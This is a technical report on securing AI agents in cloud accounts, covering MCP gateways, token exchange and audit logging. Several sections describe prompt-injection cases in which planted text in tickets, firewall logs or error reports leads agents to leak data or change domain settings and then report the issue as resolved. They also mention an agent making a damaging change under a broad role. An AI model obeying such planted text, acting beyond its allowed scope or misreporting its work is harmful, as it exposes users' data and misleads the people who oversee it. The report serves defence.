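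Amazon acknowledges the interruption but blames user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls". It says the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any developer tool or a manual change, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer. In its statement, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", although The Decoder also quotes a narrower denial that the second incident affected a customer-facing AWS service.

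The two explanations of the December event are compatible, because the role could have been too broad and the agent could also have made a bad decision with it. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a copy of the newspaper's article, reports Amazon as saying that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In its statement, Amazon doesn't say whether anyone approved the change. It says production access now requires peer review, which can catch a harmful change that the role permits.

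Nobody has suggested that an attacker was involved, and Amazon's statement doesn't mention MCP. Tests confirm that agents can take dangerous steps without an attacker. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) gave eight models tools for reading AWS logs and running commands, and intercepted the commands so that they had no effect. With ten harmless log entries, each tested five times, Claude Opus 4.6 tried a dangerous command in 9 of 50 runs and Llama 3.3 70B in 22. Some of these entries reported resolved incidents, so a model that copied the repair steps would have repeated finished work.

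### Planted text that reached agents through MCP

In 2025, the security research team General Analysis showed how an attacker could use a support ticket to leak private data from a customer of Supabase, which hosts databases for applications. In the scenario that Willison (2025) describes, a developer asks the coding agent Cursor to list the latest tickets. The agent connects through Supabase's MCP server with a role that bypasses the database's row-level rules, which normally limit the records each user can see. One ticket contains the attacker's instructions, and the agent follows them, reading private data and writing it into a field of the ticket system that the attacker can see.

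Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that MCP doesn't bypass the row-level rules and that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, but acknowledges that the server had higher privileges in this demonstration. The rules still applied to ordinary users, but they didn't protect the data when the agent read it on behalf of one of them.

In August 2026, the security startup Tenet demonstrated a similar attack that began with a request the target's firewall had blocked. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes how the Cloudflare firewall logged text that the attacker had put in the request. An agent with MCP access read the log, then used a second MCP tool to change the target's domain settings, which could redirect its web and email traffic to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs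 to Turn AI Agents Bad* adds that the agent reported the issue as resolved, so the person who had asked for help might see no reason to check.

Tenet Security had described a related attack in June in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026). Tenet planted instructions in error reports sent to Sentry, a service that tracks software faults, and found 2,388 organisations exposed. Forkast reports that agents followed the instructions even when their system prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. Sentry declined to change the underlying design, which it considered "technically not defensible", but blocked one string.

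| Case | What led to the harmful action | Did the agent use MCP? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | An instruction in the product's own code | No | The code failed to run |
| Kiro, December 2025 | A mistaken change under a broad role, according to press reports | Amazon doesn't mention it | A service interruption |
| Supabase demonstration, 2025 | Text in a support ticket | Yes | A leak of test data |
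| Tenet's Cloudflare demonstration, 2026 | Text in a firewall log | Yes | A change to domain settings |

Agents built into a cloud console can have the same weakness. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes how instructions in a customer's logs could steer Google's assistant when the customer asked it to analyse them. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2025) describes how an attacker without inside knowledge of a system can use only its public interfaces to find which inputs end up in the data its AI agent will read.

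### One planted file, four defences

Suppose a company lets suppliers upload invoices to a storage bucket, and an employee asks an agent to summarise the new ones. One file tells the agent to fetch the customer list from another bucket and email it to an outside address. The attack then takes three steps:

1. The agent opens the file, as its task requires.
2. The model follows the planted text and requests the customer list. IAM allows this because the agent's role covers both buckets.
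3. The agent sends the list with its email tool, which also has valid permissions.

No defence in this table prevents the first step, but each can affect a later one:

| Defence | Reading the customer list | Sending the list out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only cloud role | Allowed | Email still works; copying the list to another bucket fails |
| Separate role for suppliers' files | Blocked | The agent has no list to send |
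| Block on outbound messages | Allowed | Blocked on the channels it covers |
| Human approval | Blocked if the employee refuses | Blocked if the employee refuses |

A read-only role would stop the agent from deleting the invoices, but this attacker only needs read access. The role would have helped more in the Supabase demonstration, where the data leaked through a write to the database. Supabase now offers a read-only mode that runs queries as a database user without write permission and disables the tools that make changes. It still considers prompt injection the main concern in this mode, because the agent can expose whatever it reads.

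The separate role stops the attack earliest. The agent that opens suppliers' files has no access to customer records, so if it follows the planted text, the cloud denies the request. The agent's output also needs limits, because a free-form summary could pass the planted instruction to a second agent that can read those records. In a later version of Tenet's Sentry attack, Sentry's AI agent, Seer, repeated the attacker's suggested fix as its own finding, and a coding agent then acted on it.

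The invoice agent could instead return only an invoice number, a date and an amount, and ordinary software could reject anything that doesn't fit those fields. Supabase recommends a more general design called CaMeL, in which one model processes untrusted data in quarantine and another controls the actions.

To block outbound messages, a company has to find every channel through which an agent can send data. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* describes a flaw, since patched, that let the assistant leak secrets through DNS requests, the lookups that translate a domain name into a network address. A company that had blocked only email and web uploads could have missed this. Any field that outsiders can read also counts as a channel, because the agent in the Supabase demonstration leaked data through one without sending a message to an outside address.

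Approval gives the employee two chances to intervene, once before the agent reads the customer list and again before it sends the email. Reading the list may seem reasonable in a conversation about invoices. An email to an unknown address is more suspicious, provided the prompt shows the full address and the email's contents.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

An attacker who can upload invoices or trigger error messages can usually do so many times. Suppose each planted text has an independent 1% chance of success. This rate is an illustration, not a measurement. The chance that at least one of 200 texts succeeds is:

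```
1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87
```

That is about 87%. The attacker would have about a 50% chance after 69 texts. At a success rate of 0.1%, 200 texts would still give about an 18% chance.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test in which attacks on that model, released in 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Probably some situations are easy to attack while in others every attempt fails, so a calculation from the average rate overstates how much repetition helps an attacker. A company doesn't know in advance which kind of situation its agent is in.

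Rates published in 2026 depend heavily on the setting:

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same agent, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's general test, within 15 attempts | 2.8% |
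| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks through tools and outside content | 3.77% |

The Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February system card, show why one number per model isn't enough. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the July results from the security firm Gray Swan. Models are improving on that test, where attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 had succeeded 5.5% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a much lower rate, about 0.05%, when the attack arrived directly in the chat. The higher rate for indirect attacks matters more for cloud agents, since their attackers usually write in logs, files or tickets.

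Opus 5 also withstood attacks in all 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's Auto Mode was on. Auto Mode scans incoming text for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Without it, the attack success rate was 3.7%. If the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks an agent will face, the real rate with Auto Mode on could still be up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

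Shah's test most closely resembles the work of a cloud agent. He planted 32 attack texts in realistic AWS logs and other records and tested each five times. When he told the models that they could investigate and fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command exactly as written in 86.2% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but in 19.4% of trials it ran a different command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. The software relied on simple text patterns, so it may have misclassified some commands.

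Recognising an attack didn't always prevent harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a planted command as suspicious, removed the outside address from it, and then ran the rest, which changed a production setting. Among separate filters, Google's Model Armor flagged none of the 32 texts in the logs and Microsoft's Prompt Shield flagged one, although both caught the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log format.

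Tenet's Cloudflare attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the same model that never ran a planted command in Shah's test. The two tests used different software and tasks, but they also differed in the attacker's effort. Shah wrote a fixed set of texts, while Tenet had one AI agent attack another and use each refusal to find wording that the target would accept. A low success rate on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that a product will resist an attacker who can practise against it.

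### Narrow permissions or no write access?

Amazon's answer to the Kiro report treats an agent like any other tool, so its remedy is to correct the role. A narrow role limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks, no matter what the model reads.

A role that grants a permission the task requires also allows harmful uses of that permission. An agent that repairs domain settings has to be able to change them, and Tenet's attack needed only that ability. According to Tenet, the danger arises wherever the same AI reads outside data and can act on it. Shah similarly recommends read-only tools for agents that investigate faults, because planted text then can't make them grant permissions or run code.

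Removing write access doesn't prevent leaks, as the invoice example shows. Under what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", an agent can leak private data if it has access to that data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out, even if it can't change anything in the cloud. An agent without access to private data could still delete a bucket, so a company has to consider both leaks and destructive changes.

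A strict ban on write access would also block useful repairs. Logs, file names and error messages can contain text written by outsiders, so an agent that reads any of them could no longer fix a failed backup. One alternative is to let the agent investigate and propose a change in a fixed format, such as adding the backup service to a named key's access list. A separate program with its own role would make the change after checking that it is on a short list of permitted repairs. Planted text could still lead the agent to propose the wrong repair, but the program would not run an arbitrary command.

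The choice should depend on how much damage a wrong action would do. A narrow permission is probably enough for restarting a test machine, because a mistaken restart wastes only a few minutes. Agents that read outsiders' text shouldn't be able to delete data, change IAM policies or alter domain settings on their own. If they can read private data, they shouldn't be able to send messages outside the company either.

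Telling an agent not to act is weaker protection than removing its permission to act. In Shah's test, an instruction to report findings without running any fixes cut the rate at which models ran planted commands to 1.9% or less for seven of the eight models, but Llama 3.3 70B still ran them in 30% of trials. The agents in Tenet's Sentry test had instructions to ignore untrusted data, which may be harder to follow because the model first has to decide which data is untrusted.

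### Do people read approval prompts?

Both Shah and Tenet want a person to approve risky actions. Tenet's free tool for Cursor and Claude Code requires approval for every command. This approach depends on people reading what they approve, and there is little direct evidence that they do. Supabase, which has experience with such tools, recommends approving each tool call by hand but warns, without giving figures, that users will tire of it.

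The Sentry test offers some indirect evidence that approval prompts can interrupt an attack. According to Propelex, the attack succeeded 85% of the time across more than 100 consenting organisations, and failed only where an agent happened to ask before running an unfamiliar command. But the result mainly shows how seldom the agents asked, and it doesn't measure how carefully people read the prompts.

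Even a careful user can miss an attack if the confirmation prompt is incomplete or never appears. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes flaws that let some ordinary file commands run without confirmation after a user opened a malicious file. In some cases, invisible characters could disguise the commands. Supabase advises users to check that no part of a request is hidden off screen.

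Asking people for approval less often should leave them more attention for the prompts that matter. Shah suggests approving reads automatically, blocking IAM changes and shell commands, and asking about other changes. In the invoice example, the agent could then read a hundred files without interruption and ask only before sending an email. The customer list would need a separate role to protect it, because the agent could read it without a prompt.

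A company can also check whether its staff read approval prompts by recording how long each prompt stays open and occasionally inserting a harmless test request that staff ought to refuse. If most people approve the test within a second or two, the company should take the permission away from the agent or require a second person's review, as Amazon now does for production access.

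## Company gateways between agents and several clouds

A company that uses AWS, Azure and Google Cloud may run dozens of MCP servers, each with its own sign-in method, access rules and logs. It can route tool calls through a gateway, a service that checks and records them in one place.

*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a gateway that a large company runs in production. The paper doesn't name the company, but two of the email addresses it lists are at PayPal. The company's teams had built MCP servers quickly and independently. Some servers had no sign-in because their developers considered them internal, others used one API key for all callers, and a few used full OAuth. To find out which user had called a tool, staff had to compare logs from a dozen systems. When an employee left, they had to contact every server's team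 to remove that person's access.

The paper blames MCP for leaving sign-in entirely to developers, although the protocol has binding rules for servers that support it.

### One address for people and programs

Employees connect their AI application to the gateway once, with their company login. The gateway then finds the right credential for each MCP server, forwards the call and renews tokens when needed. It also lets agents search for tools, because hundreds of tool descriptions would otherwise fill the model's context. The servers behind the gateway only verify the tokens it issues, using a shared software library.

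Each server has to handle requests from both people and unattended programs at the same address. In the paper's example, an employee asks an assistant to summarise unread email, while a nightly program compiles a team calendar through the same Office 365 server. The employee's call should reach only that employee's mailbox. The program doesn't act for any particular employee, so it must not be able to get a token in any employee's name.

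| Caller | Sign-in to the gateway | What the gateway presents to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A person using their own access | Browser login, or a code approved on another device | A token in that person's name |
| An unattended program | A service account | The service account's key or token |
| A person using a tool that accepts only a service account | Browser login | The service account's credential, if this person may use it |

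The last case is the easiest to get wrong. If the gateway attached the service account's credential without checking the person's rights, anyone who could reach the tool would gain all of the account's permissions. The gateway therefore checks those rights first and records both the person and the service account, although the system behind the tool still receives only the service account's identity.

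For human users, the gateway keeps the token and gives the client a session handle, a random-looking reference to the token. Someone who steals the handle can't read the token but could probably still make calls through the gateway, so the handle needs the same protection as the token.

Other companies shouldn't copy the way this design signs in unattended programs. The programs send the service account's password, a method that OAuth's current security guidance forbids because it exposes the password to the client. The client credentials grant with a signed assertion, or workload identity federation, would avoid this.

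The evidence from Kumar and colleagues is that the gateway serves dozens of MCP servers, and that security reviewers could see from a single query of its log what every agent had done for every user in the previous month. They report no measurements of speed, outages or blocked attacks. They found the organisational work harder than the cryptography. Every server team had to agree to use the gateway, and the identity team had to turn on token exchange, which it had never needed before.

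The gateway was first set up with a public address behind a firewall, with a list of permitted IP addresses for each AI vendor. Staff had to update the firewall for every new vendor. The company is now moving to private tunnels. Requests inside a tunnel still need a valid token, because the tunnel protects only the connection.

### From one sign-in to three clouds

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to trade one token for another. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to compare last night's failed backups on all three clouds:

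1. The engineer signs in to the AI application through the company's login service. The resulting token names the engineer, and its audience is the application.
2. The application sends this token back to the login service as the "subject token". It can add an "actor token" that identifies the agent. It also names the gateway as the new audience and lists the scopes it wants.
3. The login service authenticates the application, validates the tokens and decides whether this agent may act for the engineer. If so, it issues a short-lived token for the gateway.
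4. The gateway checks that token against its own rules, then obtains a separate credential for each cloud.
5. Each cloud's IAM system decides whether the request may go ahead.

In step 3, the login service has to authenticate the application because a thief could otherwise trade a stolen token for other tokens. According to Kumar and colleagues, the most common configuration mistake also happens in this step. Administrators set the login service to expect the gateway as the first token's audience, but it should expect the application.

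The gateway's token might contain these fields, along with an issuer and an expiry time:

```json
{
  "sub": "engineer@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "backup-agent" },
  "aud": "https://gateway.example.com",
  "scope": "backups.read"
}
```

The token's `sub` field identifies the user, `act` identifies the agent acting for that user, and `aud` identifies the service meant to accept the token. Without `act`, the gateway couldn't distinguish the agent's requests from the user's own.

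Step 4 differs between the clouds. AWS can accept a signed token from an outside login service and issue temporary credentials for an IAM role. Details from the token can become session tags, which IAM policies can check. AWS describes an agent that uses such credentials to query a database within the user's own permissions. Google Cloud's token service follows the exchange standard and returns an access token for a federated identity, one that the company's login service vouches for. Azure relies on Entra's on-behalf-of access, which has its own request format and accepts only tokens that Entra issued, so engineers at a company that uses another login service also need an Entra sign-in.

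| Credential | User | Acting agent | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company token | The engineer | None | The AI application |
| Gateway token | The engineer | The backup agent | The gateway |
| AWS credentials | An IAM role, with the engineer in a session tag | Only if the company adds a tag for it | None; they work for any AWS service the role may use |
| Azure token | The engineer | None; the server that made the exchange appears as the client | Azure's management API |
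| Google Cloud token | The engineer's federated identity | None | Google Cloud's APIs |

Cloud credentials usually don't name the agent, so any rule about a particular agent has to be in the gateway. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards don't define one consistent way to name agents across different kinds of token. The draft proposes one, but it was due to expire on 29 October.

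When agents call other agents, `act` fields can be nested to show the whole chain. The service that receives the token is allowed to consider only the user and the most recent agent when it decides on access, and earlier agents are listed only for information. A rule that blocks an untrusted agent therefore won't stop that agent's request if a trusted agent passes it on.

The gateway should make a separate token exchange for each cloud. A single request that names two clouds and two scopes covers both scopes on both clouds, so permission to delete test backups on one cloud could also become permission to delete them on the other.

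An exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if the company revokes the engineer's first token, the cloud credentials may keep working until they expire. Jones and colleagues give an example of a token that lasts one minute, but AWS's temporary role credentials last at least 15 minutes.

### What the cloud providers sell

AWS sells a managed gateway called Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway. Microsoft's Azure API Management and Google's Apigee, both older products for controlling API traffic, can also sit in front of MCP servers, and Google has a separate agent gateway. Buyers can put the same questions to each provider. For AWS, the answers come mainly from AWS's *Set up inbound authorization for your gateway* and AWS's *Set up outbound authorization for your gateway*:

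| Question | AWS's gateway |
|---|---|
| How does the agent sign in? | With IAM credentials or a signed token from the company's login service |
| How does the gateway sign in to an MCP server? | With its own service role, OAuth, token exchange or an API key; it can also connect without signing in |
| Where can a company set rules for each tool? | In a policy engine, or in its own code that runs on every request |
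| Which servers can agents reach through it? | Those that an administrator has added as targets |

The identity the gateway uses to call the cloud determines whose permissions the agent gets. If the gateway uses its service role, everyone who goes through it shares one identity. Token exchange avoids this. In AgentCore Identity, the exchanged token carries both the user's identity and the agent's, according to AWS's April 2026 announcement, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange*.

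When an engineer signs in to the gateway with IAM credentials, the engineer's permissions don't apply at the MCP server. This is because AWS lets the gateway sign requests as the caller only for programs hosted on its AgentCore Runtime, not for targets of the MCP server type.

With the "Authenticate only" sign-in setting, the gateway forwards calls from any valid AWS identity, whatever its permissions, and with "No Authorization" it forwards calls from anyone. Both settings are safe only if a policy engine, the company's own code or the tool itself controls who may proceed. Administrators can use the condition key `bedrock-agentcore:GatewayAuthorizerType` to stop staff from creating open gateways.

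AWS also lets the gateway forward a caller's token unchanged to some targets, but recommends token exchange for production. One of its two guides says that forwarding requires "Authenticate only", but the other says that forwarding doesn't work with it.

Duo, a maker of sign-in software, describes enforcing rules on individual tools with code that runs on every request to AWS's gateway and reads the user's token on each tool call. This lets a company give two users of the same server access to different tools. The code has to be reliable, since a mistake in it affects every server behind the gateway.

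### Approved servers in the company's login service

When an employee connects one application directly to another, the company's login service normally doesn't see the connection, as a draft standard from the IETF explains. MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, stable since June 2026, gives the login service control over such connections. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the process:

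1. The employee signs in to the AI application with the company login, and the application keeps the resulting identity token.
2. When the application needs an MCP server, it sends the identity token to the login service and asks for access to that server.
3. The login service checks its list of approved servers and the employee's groups and role. If the rules allow access, it signs a short-lived grant.
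4. The application takes the grant to the MCP server's authorization server, which validates it and issues an access token.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, the grant shows that a specific user may reach a specific server through a specific client. The employee sees no consent page for the server and doesn't choose an account, which makes it harder to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

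The guide says that revoking access at the login service takes effect immediately in all clients. The login service can refuse new grants at once, but an access token already issued by the MCP server's own authorization server may still work until it expires.

Both the client and the server must support the extension. Model Context Protocol named Okta as the first login service, Claude and Visual Studio Code as clients, and seven servers, including those from Atlassian, Figma and Supabase. None of the seven belongs to AWS, Azure or Google Cloud, so companies still needed another way to control access to their cloud accounts. Okta (2026) described its work with Claude as a beta programme whose customers included Ramp, Webflow and HubSpot.

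The extension controls which servers an employee can use, but the tool calls that follow don't pass through the login service. If a token allows both reading and deleting, only the server or a gateway can apply different rules to each. A company that approves a server also has little assurance about tools that the developer adds later. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend an allow list of tools and their versions, with regular checks that they remain secure. A company can keep such a list by running its own copy of the MCP Registry software, which the NSA suggests for enrolling servers for internal use.

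### Credentials in one place, delay and unseen servers

A gateway that can reach three clouds is a valuable target. The Australian guidance warns that agent systems attract attackers because they gather user data, company data and API keys. An intruder in the gateway could use every stored key and exchange users' tokens as they arrive.

Working without a gateway is hardly safer, because the keys would be spread over dozens of servers, often in plain-text files. Token exchange reduces the number of keys to store, although older services may still need a stored key. AWS keeps these keys in Secrets Manager, and its example policies let the gateway's role read only a named secret. A company can also run separate gateways for production and testing, or for public and confidential data. This fits the NSA's advice to group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. The company still needs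 narrow cloud roles however it arranges its gateways.

The delay depends mostly on how often the gateway exchanges tokens. Chinthareddy (2025), in *Enterprise Identity Integration for AI-Assisted Developer Services*, timed token checks in a prototype MCP server. A check took about 5 milliseconds when the server already had the login service's public keys, and 25 to 35 when it had to fetch them. A whole tool call took 90 to 120 milliseconds. A gateway adds another network connection, which Chinthareddy didn't measure.

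An exchange takes longer than a check, at 100 to 200 milliseconds in the Microsoft engineers' on-behalf-of project. At that rate, an agent that made 40 calls across three clouds would wait four to eight seconds if the gateway made an exchange for every call. If the gateway made one exchange per cloud and then reused the stored credentials, the wait would be 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. However, a stored credential can still work after the company has decided to withdraw access.

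The hardest objection to answer is that a gateway can inspect only the calls that go through it. A developer can bypass it by running an MCP server on a laptop with the cloud credentials stored there. The NSA recommends regular network scans for unauthorised MCP servers, but a server that uses the local transport opens no network port, so a scan won't find it.

Removing direct access to production works better than searching for every local server. The company could limit engineers' everyday roles to test systems and allow access to production only through the gateway. A local server would then have no production credentials to use. Engineers who need direct access in an emergency would still have it, and an agent on their laptop might be able to use it too.

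### What companies do and what agencies advise

There is little evidence on how many companies use gateways. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering*, interviewed 20 people at eight financial technology and internet companies, but give no figure for gateways. They do report on access control:

- Only 30% of teams could set permissions for individual API operations. Most distinguished only between administrators and regular users.
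- Only 20% of participants reported active defences, such as detection of prompt injection.
- 70% wanted central registries of MCP tools, mainly to avoid building the same tool twice.

The 30% probably refers to the people interviewed, since 30% of eight companies isn't a whole number. The researchers chose people who already worked with MCP, so the results can't show how common these practices are elsewhere.

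Participants from financial technology companies said their teams avoided connections to outside APIs and saw almost no risk of external attack. They may be underestimating the risk if their agents read text from customers, which can contain a prompt injection. Of the participants from internet companies, 80% named prompt injection and agents exceeding their permissions as the main risks.

All 20 participants said that finding the source of a fault was the hardest part of repairing an MCP system. A gateway gives them one place to look, but one participant warned that every additional service is another that can fail.

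The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies call for a central decision on each agent action. They also want each agent to have its own identity in a trusted registry. Companies should regularly compare this registry with the agents that are running, and systems should refuse any unregistered agent. But the agencies warn against relying on a single security mechanism.

The NSA is more cautious about gateways that inspect the content of MCP messages. In May 2026 it described such products as limited and still maturing, and advised care when using them with sensitive data. For private data it prefers a local MCP server, which reduces the risk of leaks to an outside operator. A company can follow this advice and keep central control by running the server on its own network behind the gateway, rather than on a developer's laptop, where it would bypass the gateway's checks.

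## What the clouds' logs record, and how to cut off an agent

Suppose an agent with valid permissions reads a confidential contract at 14:02 and deletes a storage container at 14:05. (AWS and Google Cloud call such a container a bucket.) A gateway has a record of these calls only if they went through it, so investigators also need the clouds' own logs. With default settings, those logs would usually show the deletion but not the read:

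| Cloud | Reading the file at 14:02 | Deleting the container at 14:05 | Identity in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | S3 data event, off by default | S3 management event, on by default | The IAM user or role session, with a mark for the MCP server |
| Azure, shared identity | Storage resource log, off by default | Activity log (on by default) or storage resource log (off) | The server's managed identity |
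| Azure, on-behalf-of access | Storage resource log, off by default | Activity log (on by default) or storage resource log (off) | The user and the server's application |
| Google Cloud | Data Access log, off by default | Admin Activity log, on by default | The account the agent signed in with |

All three providers log changes to resources separately from access to the data inside them. Data access can produce a huge number of log entries, so customers generally have to turn on that logging and pay for it. Turning it on after an incident doesn't recover records of earlier reads.

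Even the record of the deletion may be incomplete. AWS and Google Cloud delete a bucket only once it is empty, so the agent would first have had to delete the files in it. Both clouds log file deletions as data access, which the default logs omit, so those logs show that the bucket was deleted but not which files it held.

### Two AWS events for one call

AWS's CloudTrail service records API activity. When an agent reads the contract through the AWS MCP Server, CloudTrail can record two events, one for the tool call and one for the request the server then sends to S3.

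AWS's logging guide calls the tool-call event `CallTool`. The event contains the tool's exact arguments, the text of the result, and the caller's identity and IP address. It leaves out the prefix that MCP clients put before a tool's name, so an investigator has to search for `call_aws`, not `aws___call_aws`. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, CloudTrail normally omits the arguments or the result entirely if they exceed 100 KB, so a long script could be missing from the record.

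The S3 event shows which request reached the file. This is a shortened, invented example:

```json
{
  "eventSource": "s3.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "GetObject",
  "eventCategory": "Data",
  "userIdentity": {
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/Contracts/engineer@example.com",
    "invokedBy": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com"
  },
  "sourceIPAddress": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com",
  "userAgent": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com"
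}
```

The last three fields all identify the MCP server. Gaonkar notes in *I Switched to the Agent Toolkit for AWS. Here's Why* that a request from a terminal would show the person's own IP address instead. The S3 event therefore shows that the request came through MCP but not which machine it came from. To identify the machine, the investigator needs the tool-call event or the sign-in record.

The `arn` field contains the role and the session name. Here the session name is the engineer's email address, which a company login service can supply. If everyone's sessions have the same name, the event identifies only the role. In either case, the event doesn't identify the AI application.

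AWS's training exercise *CloudTrail* searches for the MCP marker in the `additionalEventData` field instead of `invokedBy`. The sample event in AWS's post on securing agents has no `additionalEventData` field, so searching for `invokedBy` is probably more reliable.

Self-run servers don't add these marks, but their developers can have them attach tags when they assume an IAM role. CloudTrail records the tags in the `AssumeRole` event, and an investigator can then match later events to them by session name. AWS's sample code names every session `mcp-server-session`, so a server with many users should create a different name for each user or conversation.

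### Does AWS log tool calls by default?

AWS's documentation is contradictory about whether tool calls appear in CloudTrail's Event history. The logging guide says that recent events appear there without any setup, but its sample tool-call event belongs to the category "Data", and Event history shows only management events.

AWS's *Logging data events* says that customers must turn on data events and select each type of resource they want to log. Neither the August 2026 version nor an October copy for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud lists a type for the AWS MCP Server.

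Other AWS servers log differently, so one server's logging can't be inferred from another's. For the SageMaker Unified Studio server, AWS shows tool calls as management events, with the arguments and results masked. For the EKS server, AWS says CloudTrail captures initialisation and "full access tool calls", so read-only calls may not be logged.

It is safest to assume that tool calls to the AWS MCP Server are data events, which a company has to turn on, although AWS doesn't document which resource type to select. A company can check by making a harmless call and looking for it in Event history and in its own trail, the stored copy of its CloudTrail events. If the call appears in neither, the company should ask AWS which type to select and rely on the events from S3 and other services until it gets an answer.

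These later events probably keep their usual category, management or data, so CloudTrail records the bucket's deletion by default but not the reading of the contract. AWS's post on securing agents says that they are data events too, which seems too broad. In the training exercise, a search of only management events finds virtual machines that an agent launched through the MCP server. The SageMaker documentation also shows a marked request to another service as a management event.

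To limit the cost, a company can turn on data events only for the buckets that hold confidential files. It has to include read events, because logging only writes would miss the read at 14:02.

### From a call to an OAuth sign-in

According to Classmethod (2026), AWS introduced its audit events for OAuth in July 2026. `AuthorizeOAuth2Access` records that a user approved an application, and `CreateOAuth2Token` records that AWS issued or renewed a token. Both contain the application's client ID and the IP address the request came from.

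The token event also contains an identifier for the sign-in session, `signInSessionArn`. According to AWS, API calls made with the token carry the same identifier under the name `aws:SignInSessionArn`. To find out which application deleted the bucket, an investigator can match the identifier in the deletion event to the token event and read the client ID there.

A company should test this in advance, because AWS's guides don't include a sample API call that shows the identifier. CloudTrail has a field that can list condition keys, but trails don't include it. The identifier may still appear in the session details, as it does in AWS's sample token event. If it doesn't, the company may be able to add it by storing events in an event data store, a searchable CloudTrail database that can include condition keys.

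The tool-call event also has a `sessionId` field, but it identifies the MCP session, not the OAuth sign-in. Investigators shouldn't rely on this field, because AWS's sample uses a 2024 version of the protocol and the July 2026 revision removed MCP sessions. Agents that connect through the signing proxy have no OAuth session, so investigators can link their records only by IAM identity, time and resource.

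Companies that use AWS's own gateway need to turn on another log, because CloudTrail doesn't capture gateway requests by default, according to AWS's *Enable CloudTrail data event logging for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway resources*. Even with this logging on, the event may not identify the caller. A Japanese troubleshooting post, Classmethod's *Amazon Connect の統合で Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway を設定したが、Amazon Connect 側にツールが反映されなかったのでその原因を特定してみた*, shows a failed request from August 2026 whose caller appears only as "anonymous".

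### Azure's three logs

Azure's activity log records changes to resources but not reads. It needs no setup and keeps entries for 90 days. The deletion at 14:05 appears there if the tool sent it to Azure's management API. But if the tool used Azure Storage's own API, which can also delete a container, the deletion appears only in the storage account's resource log. The reading of the contract also appears only in that log. The company has to turn on resource logs, so if it relies on the activity log alone, it could miss both events.

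Entra's sign-in logs record when a user or program obtained a token, not what they did with it. One token can serve many calls, so a single entry may relate to both a read and a deletion. On-behalf-of exchanges normally appear among the "non-interactive" user sign-ins, and managed identity sign-ins have a separate list, so an investigator who checks only the interactive sign-ins would miss both.

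With a shared identity, the activity and resource logs identify only the server, so the investigator needs the MCP server's own log to find out who was calling it at 14:05. With on-behalf-of access, the entries identify the user and usually the server's application too.

On a laptop, the MCP server often uses the engineer's Azure CLI login. Its requests then reach Azure under the same user and client application as commands the engineer types. Azure has no general equivalent of AWS's MCP mark, so the log entry may not show whether the engineer or the agent deleted a container.

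The audit log of an Azure SQL database shows the same difference, according to Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026). With on-behalf-of access, the field `obo_middle_tier_app_id` identifies the application that acted for the user. The log also contains the SQL statement. A company can send these records to Azure's Log Analytics, where Microsoft's sample query lists the user, application and statement together.

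### Why Google Cloud doesn't log the read

Google Cloud gives every IAM permission a type, and the type determines which log records its use. According to Google Cloud, operations that need an `ADMIN_WRITE` permission, such as deleting a bucket, go into the Admin Activity log, which is always on. Operations that read or write data, or read a resource's settings, go into the Data Access log, which customers generally have to turn on. The main exception is BigQuery, whose ordinary Data Access logs are on by default.

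Calls to Google's MCP servers have entries of their own, which an administrator can find by adding `/mcp` to the service's name. For Cloud Storage, Google's pattern gives this filter:

```
protoPayload.serviceName="storage.googleapis.com/mcp"
```

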